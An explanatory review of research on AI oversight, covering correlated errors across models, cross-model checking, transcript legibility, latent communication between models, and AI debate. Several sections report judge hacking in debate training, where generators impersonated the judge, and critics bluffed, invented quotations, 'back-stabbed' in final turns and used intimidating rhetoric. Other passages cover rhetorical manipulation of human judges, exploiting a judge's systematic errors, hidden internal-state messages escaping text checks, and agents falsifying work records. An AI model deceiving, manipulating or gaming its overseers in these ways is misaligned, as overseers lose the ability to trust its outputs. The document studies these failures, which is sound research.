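Pavlíček and colleagues then tested a second stage that could overrule a judge. Some models proposed quotations for and against the claim, and another model, the auditor, decided what the quotations proved. Changing the auditor from the larger Qwen to Gemma didn't make the auditor's mistakes more independent of the Qwen judge. Using the smaller Qwen as auditor brought the biggest improvement. It raised the larger Qwen judge's score by 10 percentage points, to 186 correct verdicts, but the smaller Qwen had also reached 186 by itself.

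*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 15 models from five families. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity, then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

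The reason is that models can accept the same false claim by coincidence as well as through correlated errors:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is their error correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the new second model is slightly worse and accepts 23%, that share rises to 9.0%, which cancels about half the improvement. Across all the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

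### Predicting which models will fail together

If the developer's name is a poor guide to independence, an overseer needs another way to choose models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program, similar to those that make zip files, to compare how 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share patterns of wording and structure. To correct for length and for how often each character appears, the researchers repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled.

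Models whose answers differed more in structure made the same mistakes somewhat less often on all ten tests, which were unrelated to the original prompts. The average correlation between structural difference and shared mistakes was −0.22 after controlling for ability and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers controlled for structural differences.

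They then used the measure to pick groups of five models. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions. Other groups of equally able models gave 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right, so selecting models this way removed about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, had so little diversity.

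Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared mistakes without an answer key. They gave models pairs of contradictory statements, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. The method misses shared errors when both models are consistently wrong, for example when both accept "larger" and reject "smaller".

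They also trained a detector to find the remaining shared mistakes from the models' internal activity. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, this fell to 64–66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Experiments that change only the data

None of these studies isolates the effect of different training data. They compare existing models that also differ in size, design and later training, and whose training data overlap to an unknown degree. A proper test would compare models that differ only in their training data, and researchers have run very few such tests.

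*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), an early study of image classifiers, found that two classifiers' mistakes overlapped less as their training methods became more different, and least when they learned from different datasets. This supports the idea that training on different data makes AI systems more independent, but the classifiers were much simpler than today's language models.

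The closest test with language models is about refusing harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues took small models trained on 25 different collections of text, with three separate runs on each collection, and gave them all the same safety training. They then compared which attempts to get around that safety training succeeded. The correlation in success rates was 0.984 between two models from the same run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same text, and 0.779 between models trained on different text.

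So most of the difference between models came from retraining with new random starting values and the text in a new order. Using different text as well added little. If the same were true of factual mistakes, an overseer could get almost as much independence from two models trained on the same data as from two trained on different data.

There are reasons to doubt it. Some of the 25 collections may differ only in how their makers filtered or mixed the same sources, and the shared safety training probably made the models more alike. Facts also differ from refusals, since no amount of retraining on the same documents will teach a model about a drug's side effect if none of them mentions it.

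A similar test of factual mistakes would be possible with existing models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used models from the same set of 25 to study how training data affects bias. No published study seems to have used these models to measure how often those trained on different data get the same facts wrong.

Models each trained on a single language would allow another test of whether different training data leads to different mistakes. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses a family of such models, comparably trained and covering 350 languages. It tests whether the models develop similar internal representations, but not whether they make the same mistakes.

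Levine and colleagues have come closest to a clean comparison of models trained on text from different historical periods. They trained one model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They trained a second model of the same design on the same amount of modern web text, and it is available to other researchers as talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*. They compared how many questions the two models answered correctly but did not report how much their mistakes overlapped. There also seem to be no experiments that train otherwise identical models on separate subjects, such as medicine and law, and compare their mistakes.

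There is therefore almost no direct evidence on whether training language models on different data makes their factual mistakes independent. The studies of existing models show only that buying models from different companies does not guarantee independence.

### The price of being different

Training a model on different data to make it independent may also make it less capable. On average, Talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language comprehension and arithmetic.

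Some of the remaining gap may come from transcription errors rather than the age of the text. Computers transcribed the old books and newspapers from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Better transcription could therefore make Talkie more capable without adding newer text to its training data.

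A model trained only on old text can be more authentic but less useful, even when the subject is the past. In *Chronologic*, the basic version of one such model, Talkie, did best among the models scored on how much probability they gave to genuine answers from the period. But when models had to write out a missing piece of text, it scored 1.5, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8.

The value of a weaker but more independent checker depends on how the overseer uses it. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. One checker is also right 90% of the time, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first system's. It disagrees with 45 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, with 45 of the right ones. Another checker is right only 70% of the time but is fully independent. It disagrees with 70 of the wrong answers and 270 of the right ones.

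An overseer with time to investigate 340 disagreements will find more errors with the weaker checker. If there is only time for 90, the stronger checker is better, because half of its objections are justified, compared with about a fifth of the weaker one's.

Adding weaker systems to a vote can make it less accurate. If a system that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent systems that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time. Debate is more demanding than voting because a critic has to find the flaw and explain it. In the original experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A system trained on less data might not meet that condition, however independent it was.

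A different system may still be valuable for what it knows, or because it is less likely to collude. Goel and colleagues found evidence of the first benefit when they trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had overlapped less. This correlation doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the gains, because the tasks may have differed in other ways. Showing that would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

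## What can people learn from reading the exchange?

A person who reads an exchange between AI systems may learn where the systems disagree, what evidence bears on the dispute, and which answers are doubtful. Researchers also read these exchanges for signs of how the systems tend to behave. So far, comparing models has been more useful for finding doubtful answers than for predicting behavior.

### A second model's surprise

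A model can be confident and wrong, so its own uncertainty often gives no warning of an error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, looked for a better warning in the probability that a second model assigns to each token of the answer. The second model processes the question and the answer but generates no text. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

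The measure of surprise is

surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the second model gave to each token. If it gave every token a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2. If it gave every token 1%, the surprise is 100.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of small models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they compared the first model's wrong answers with its right ones. The second model found the wrong answer more surprising 73% of the time on average, while the first model was more uncertain about the wrong answer 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the figures were 90% and 50%, so OLMo was about as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. On this test, a second model of similar size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one, which supports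 the hope that different models have different blind spots.

One model's surprise at another's answer fails as a warning of error when both models have the same gaps in knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally accurate. Qwen's surprise was higher for Mistral's wrong answers than for its right ones in only 42% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 85%. Unusual wording can also make a correct answer look suspicious.

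Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether the answer was right. On MMLU this scored 52%, little better than guessing. For these small models, the stated verdict was less informative than the probabilities, which readers of a transcript don't see. Another option is to have the second model answer the question itself and treat a mismatch as a warning. Among pairs of models that clearly differed in accuracy, this worked about as well as surprise on MMLU (76% against 75%) and far better on school mathematics (90% against 62%), though it takes more computation.

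In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiment did not test the case where overseers most need a warning, which is when the checker is the weaker model. Surprise also shows only that two models differ, so someone still has to find out which is right.

### Disputes over meaning

Sometimes two models disagree and neither is wrong. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a proposed American rule on what food stores must stock to accept food benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule about 93–96% of the time. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. On 78.3%, they gave three or four different arguments between them.

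For example, a convenience store worker wrote that the rule would force stores to display perishable food that would spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this a burden on small stores, Gemini labeled it inventory waste, and the other two labeled it an effect on small businesses. All of these labels are defensible, but an official who read only the labels would learn about the waste only from Gemini's.

Najera and colleagues propose that people concentrate on the comments that divide the models. This would hardly reduce the work when the models label comments freely, because they disagreed in some way about 1,242 of the 1,260 comments. Some of those differences are probably just wording, since the researchers had to choose how similar two labels must be to count as the same argument. When the models had to choose from 17 categories devised by human experts, they agreed fully on 29.9% of comments. They chose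 three or four different categories, or disagreed about whether the comment expressed support or opposition, on only 266. People could manage to read that many, but Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppresses disagreement without resolving it.

In a smaller study, one person labeled 40 of the comments, looked at the models' labels, and could then revise their own. Of the 21 labels the person changed, 12 matched an argument that a model had named, and 9 introduced an argument that no model had named in the first round. The models' labels may have prompted some new thinking as well as copying, although the person might have changed some labels on a second reading anyway.

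The study did not measure whether the new labels were better. For a comment about families who can't afford healthy food, the person read the models' labels and then replaced a label about "less-affluent people" with one about the health of the whole population, which arguably lost the commenter's point. Because the person labeled all 40 comments, the study also didn't test whether disagreement leads people to the comments that most need their attention.

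A transcript can also end in agreement when the participants have misunderstood each other. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before fixing a program. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, but the lead meant Lua-Torch, an older system that the client still uses. Neither knows they disagree, so asking them to look for the crux would not help.

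Liu and colleagues have a model read a meeting transcript and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed on, such as which version of Torch the engineer should learn. Each participant answers separately, and different answers expose a misunderstanding. In 18 meetings with 43 people, the method found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

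Hidden misunderstandings are harder to find by reading the transcript alone than by also questioning each participant. On invented dialogues with planted misunderstandings, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.2% when it listed the hidden disagreements it suspected, and 49.5% when it wrote questions that another model answered as each participant. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained to write such questions scored 51.8%. Even this method misses many misunderstandings because they depend on goals and assumptions that nobody mentioned. Still, an overseer can easily question AI systems separately. When Liu and colleagues added their model to groups of AI agents, the groups did better on two tests, one of them in programming.

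### Evidence a reader can check

A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased them. In the salivary gland example, model B might choose "both" because that was the right answer to the previous three questions, then give an anatomical reason. Zhang and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

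The reader can still check the reason model B gives. If an atlas shows part of the gland above the floor of the mouth, the argument is sound, regardless of why the model chose its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency" and work out when it gives a person good grounds to accept a claim.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, those two entries prove the model wrong. A check that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing the check, however cleverly the model replied. The organizer therefore locks the schedule and the records in advance, writes a complete list of requirements before talking to the model, and picks at random which ones to check. The organizer may also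 ask the model to explain an entry, but a good explanation doesn't count as a passed check.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the broken requirement, so it takes 59 checks to reduce the chance of never finding it to below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would always find it. Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose an error. For example, a simple mathematical test catches a mistake in the multiplication of two large tables of numbers at least half the time. A wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests.

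The person must also carry out the checks correctly. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues assume that someone who repeats the whole multiplication by hand gets it right about 94% of the time. If the person runs five simple tests instead, the risk of accepting a wrong result falls from about 6% to 3%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a right one also falls, from 94% to 91%. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and the researchers' simulations used a second model in place of the person. Most questions people would want AI systems to debate, such as whether a drug is worth testing, lack a test with a known chance of catching a mistake.

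### Two copies of a model left to talk

In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into spiritual language when they talked to each other without a task. The company called this a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a condition that a system tends toward from many starting points. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview, Bowman and Fish say that the copies usually began discussing consciousness early on, then thanked each other at length, then exchanged mantras and spiral emoji. If the conversation went on long enough, the copies fell nearly silent, perhaps sending a single candle emoji after many empty turns.

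Bowman favors the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that training gives the model a slight tendency to be warm and curious, and each copy responds to the other's warmth with a little more. If every reply were 5% warmer than the last, the fiftieth would be more than eleven times as warm as the start. One of the interviewers objected that a feedback loop should make the conversation increasingly excited, whereas these conversations eventually calmed down. Fish agreed that the shifts between phases were still unexplained.

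Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, compares how several generations of models talk with copies of themselves. For each model, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies, starting with a version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centered on uncertainty, often about its own experience.

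The way conversations ended also changed from model to model. The bliss state occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji. Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. Anthropic says it is unclear whether such differences amount to personalities in any meaningful sense or are stylistic habits from training.

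The rules of the test probably produced some of this behavior. Fish reported that when models could end a conversation at any time, they typically stopped before the deepest part of the bliss state. Mythos Preview's long goodbyes may also be partly due to the fixed length of 30 turns. But the model also tends to end conversations with people sooner than they expect, so the test did capture a habit that the model shows elsewhere.

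Mythos Preview was less consistent in how it treated other AI systems. In one open conversation, two copies wrote a sonnet together and thanked each other. But when Mythos Preview gave work to subagents (AI agents that do parts of a larger task), Anthropic's staff sometimes found it "disrespectful". It gave curt commands, left out context that the subagents needed, and once told a subagent to hurry because it might die. An overseer who had read only the sonnet would have had little reason to expect Mythos Preview to treat subagents this way.

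Open conversations are also a poor way to find rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 200 conversations has an 18% chance of including at least one case. The chance is even lower if the behavior requires a difficult task or access to tools, which these conversations lacked.

Even a more realistic test may mislead if the model treats it as fiction. Bowman described a test in which a model found evidence of wrongdoing and emailed it to an obviously made-up address for an investigative reporter. He thought the model recognized the scenario as fiction and was playing along, and he concluded that such transcripts predict real behavior less well than people might think. Models may also get better at recognizing artificial tests. In a separate Anthropic experiment, more capable Claude models were better at distinguishing messages written by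 people from a model's imitations.

### What the transcript leaves out

Many models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the other participants usually don't see it. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 25 times whether it endorsed the company's written statement of how its models should behave, and every answer began with "yes". In its private reasoning, the model often considered how to avoid both flattery and "performing criticism to seem independent". Someone who read only the answers would not know this. Access to private reasoning would help, but that reasoning can be incomplete too, and agents have sometimes falsified the records of their work.

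Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 made legibility one of ten principles for managing AI agents. They distinguish it from auditability, which means people can reconstruct what an agent did. A complete log of 10,000 actions may be auditable, but it is legible only if a person can understand why the agent took them. The group advises developers to present an agent's plans, tool use and reasoning in a form reviewers can follow. It advises whoever deploys the agent to choose which important decisions to point out to users as they happen.

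People can read only a small part of what large groups of agents write. Suppose 100 agents each send 50 messages of 100 words a day. At 240 words a minute, one person would need almost 35 hours to read a day's messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may overload human oversight faster than people can intervene.

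A model could summarize the messages, but the overseer's view of the exchange would then depend on which themes that model selected.

Agents' writing may also drift until only other agents can understand it, which Reid and colleagues list as a possible failure. Anthropic observed a mild form of this in Mythos Preview, which sometimes wrote densely and left out context that readers needed. Its notes in computer code often referred to details that a reader wouldn't have. Several engineers said their ability to check the model's work had become the bottleneck. Instructions could improve the model's writing, so this shorthand is at least partly correctable.

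### Passing internal states instead of words

AI systems don't have to communicate in words. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal states, and uses them to choose what to write next. The text shows the choice but leaves out most of the computation behind it, including the alternatives and how likely each one was. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on "latent communication", in which one model passes some of its internal states directly to another.

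The main attraction of sending internal states instead of text is speed. Normally, the first model writes a message one token at a time and the second model has to process it. If the second model receives the internal states, it can skip some of that work. The states can also hold more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of a single internal state at more than 40,000 bits. That comparison overstates the advantage, because a text message can contain many tokens and the receiver may have no use for much of the internal state.

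Passing internal states saves time only if

time saved > setup time + (size of the data ÷ connection speed) + conversion time + loading time

Suppose sending states instead of text saves three seconds of writing and reading, but the states take up 4 gigabytes and the connection carries 1 gigabyte per second. The transfer takes four seconds, so text would have been faster. Latent communication therefore suits long texts and models that run on the same machine better than short messages over a slow network.

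It also works better between copies of one model than between different models, because the same numbers can mean different things in models with different training. Twelve of the 18 works assume that the sender and receiver are the same model, and only two describe methods for connecting models with different designs. This is a drawback for an overseer who wants models with different training to check each other.

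The main advantage of plain language for oversight is that people can read it. They can quote a sentence back to a model, ask a third model to assess it, or show it to an expert years later. If models exchange internal numbers instead, people need special tools to interpret them, and those tools may give wrong interpretations. Faulty or malicious data can also affect the receiving model's later answers without leaving a readable trace. Liu cites a 2026 experiment in which checks of the visible text did not detect tampering with the internal states.

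According to Liu, the field has settled on a compromise in which models use words where people need to supervise them and internal states for intermediate steps. This is reasonable for a system that only has to deliver a good final answer. In a debate, however, the judge needs to read the intermediate steps, because they contain the objections and replies.

Liu suggests that where oversight matters, models should send a short readable message along with their internal states and use cryptography to tie the two together. This would let people check that nobody altered either part in transit, but not whether the message fairly describes the internal states.

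## Can AI debaters manipulate the judge?

A debater is rewarded for winning, and the judge decides who wins. If the judge always recognized the truth, a debater could win only by telling the truth. But judges make mistakes, and a debater that wins by exploiting one gets the same reward as a debater that wins by pointing out a real flaw in its opponent's argument.

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar 60% of the time when both argue plainly, and an impressive style adds 9 percentage points to the chances of whoever uses it. The honest debater's chances fall to 51% if only the liar uses the style, and return to 60% if both do. Each side does better with the style whatever the other does, so training will push both toward it, and the judge will read worse debates.

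The opponent's rebuttal is supposed to prevent manipulation. In the salivary gland example, model A might obscure its wrong answer with anatomical Latin. Model B can reply that the Latin is irrelevant to whether part of the gland lies above the muscle, and cite the atlas page that shows it. This works only if model B detects the trick and gets to speak after it, and the judge finds the atlas more convincing than the Latin. Model B's goal is also to win, so it may use tricks too.

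### Four rhetorical techniques

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much style can influence human judges. They used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent character whom readers had suspected most. In three separate speeches, each model presented facts, made its accusation and replied to the other side. The models could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any.

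The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four techniques. One was anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stay close to what they hear first. The others were length, technical jargon and logical fallacies, such as presenting two explanations as the only possible ones. The researchers applied each technique to the right side as often as to the wrong one. They ended up with 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones.

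Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The estimated shifts for the individual techniques were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

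The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and an ordinary attempt might achieve less. But training selects arguments in a similar way, by reinforcing the ones that win.

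The experiment provides less evidence about rebuttals. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the plain version of the argument. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence people even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but no opponent in these debates had the chance to respond to the rewritten speeches. A live opponent could have pointed out, for instance, that there was a third explanation.

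After giving their verdicts, 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side that had used a rhetorical technique. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the other readers (p = .014). Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, or people may find fault more readily with a side they have just rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that speaking second was an advantage in debates on subjective questions. Having both debaters write at the same time avoids any effect of speaking order.

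### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use. Training experiments can test whether models discover such techniques for themselves. In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself about stories the judge couldn't read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that this improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

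*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on math problems, with no hidden text for the judge to depend on. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as another's training reward. A model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played two roles. As the generator, it solved problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

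The researchers kept the judge frozen, so it never learned from its mistakes. They used the answer key only for measurement, since a developer who had one for the real task wouldn't need a judge.

When the same model was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

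With a critic, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also stayed stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this ability with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
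| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of an answer key. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, based on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

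The stability matters more in practice. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak is safer to use than one that soon declines, even if their peaks are almost equal.

The experiment also suggests why judge hacking is so easy to learn. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with an answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model trained to satisfy the judge lost less of its ability to earn rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn a trick on a few exploitable problems and use it on all the others.

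In another test, the generator was instructed to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction because correct solutions received more reward. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to overcome than a learned goal.

### Why the critic gets at most 150 words

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was mistaking length for quality. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers believe that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

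The limit has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. For example, step 14 of a proof might implicitly assume what step 30 is meant to establish. The critic has to explain both steps and how they are connected, and a judge who reads a compressed version may mistake the objection for a quibble. This would matter more for a long research report than for a competition problem.

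Word limits did not make the critic honest either. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

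The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the generator a rebuttal helped a good deal, as training with the weakened judge then produced a generator nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. However, the rebuttals were not well-reasoned arguments, since they included capital letters and accusations against the critic.

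Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They trained only the critic, using an answer key and solutions from a fixed generator. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A critic that can recognize the right answer may still fail to convince the judge of it.

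### Critics that learned to mislead

A similar experiment produced much more judge hacking. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their debate, the generator proposed a solution, the critic responded, the generator replied and the critic had the last word.

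The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. It also learned to "back-stab" by first agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attacking it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, showed the same trend, but later.

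Untrained critics seem to do this less often. The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments fabricated objections in 0.8–1.7% of cases on the puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on the programming problems. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Surprisingly, the generator in the Qwen experiment still became more accurate. With the Llama judge, its accuracy ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained with an answer key. This is probably because the researchers compared eight attempts at each problem and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but they still beat the average more often than wrong ones do.

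That may be good enough for a developer who only wants a better generator and discards the debates, but it doesn't help a doctor who relies on the verdict. Wells and colleagues also caution that their published results come from a single random seed, and that they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

They blame the rules, which give the critic no incentive to be honest and let it speak last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would make debate robust or whether subtler tricks would keep appearing.

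Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They point out that Qwen could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write while reasoning. The length of the critiques may matter more. Each turn in the Qwen experiment could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, and the critics in the Gemini experiment also dominated when they had no word limit. The Llama judge may also have been more susceptible to intimidation. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

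It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 programs for a task and keeping the one the judge rated highest. When the judge read only the program, this selection raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the problem, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Also selecting the critic's most successful arguments brought only small, statistically insignificant gains, though the test used just ten programming questions. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that didn't learn alongside the generator brought no improvement.

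Debate may also protect the judge from manipulation without helping it solve harder problems, as the theory suggests it should. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisits the 2018 experiment in which a judge sees only a few pixels of an image. As the agents became better at influencing a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate and debate did not. But debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's own verdicts on random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed mainly to stop the other side from choosing misleading pixels.

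### Mistakes a debater can aim for

A judge's random mistakes are manageable. If the judge misreads one payment in ten at random, five separate readings will produce a wrong majority less than 1% of the time. But if the judge always misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1, debater A can claim that a $71 payment was only $11 and adjust the totals to match. Debater B correctly leads the judge down to that payment, but the judge reads "$11" every time, so A wins even if the judge reads it five times.

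Voudouris, Witte and Akata make this argument more generally in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A recursive debate repeatedly splits a claim into smaller ones, as in the example of the 1,024 payments. *Judge hacking* shows that systematic errors by the judge could allow a dishonest debater to win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The proofs that honesty can win assume that the judge answers the last, simplest question correctly, or at least does not err predictably.

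Debaters can manipulate even a judge with a low overall error rate, because they influence which questions reach the judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes this problem. Suppose people are wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions they usually face, or 1%. If trained debaters learn to steer every dispute toward one of those 100, the judge could be wrong every time.

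The institute proposes a rule to counter this. One debater argues that a claim is true. The other argues that it is false and may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. The first debater wins only if its argument holds up when those answers go against it. In theory, this protects against the judge's errors without anyone needing to know which answers are wrong.

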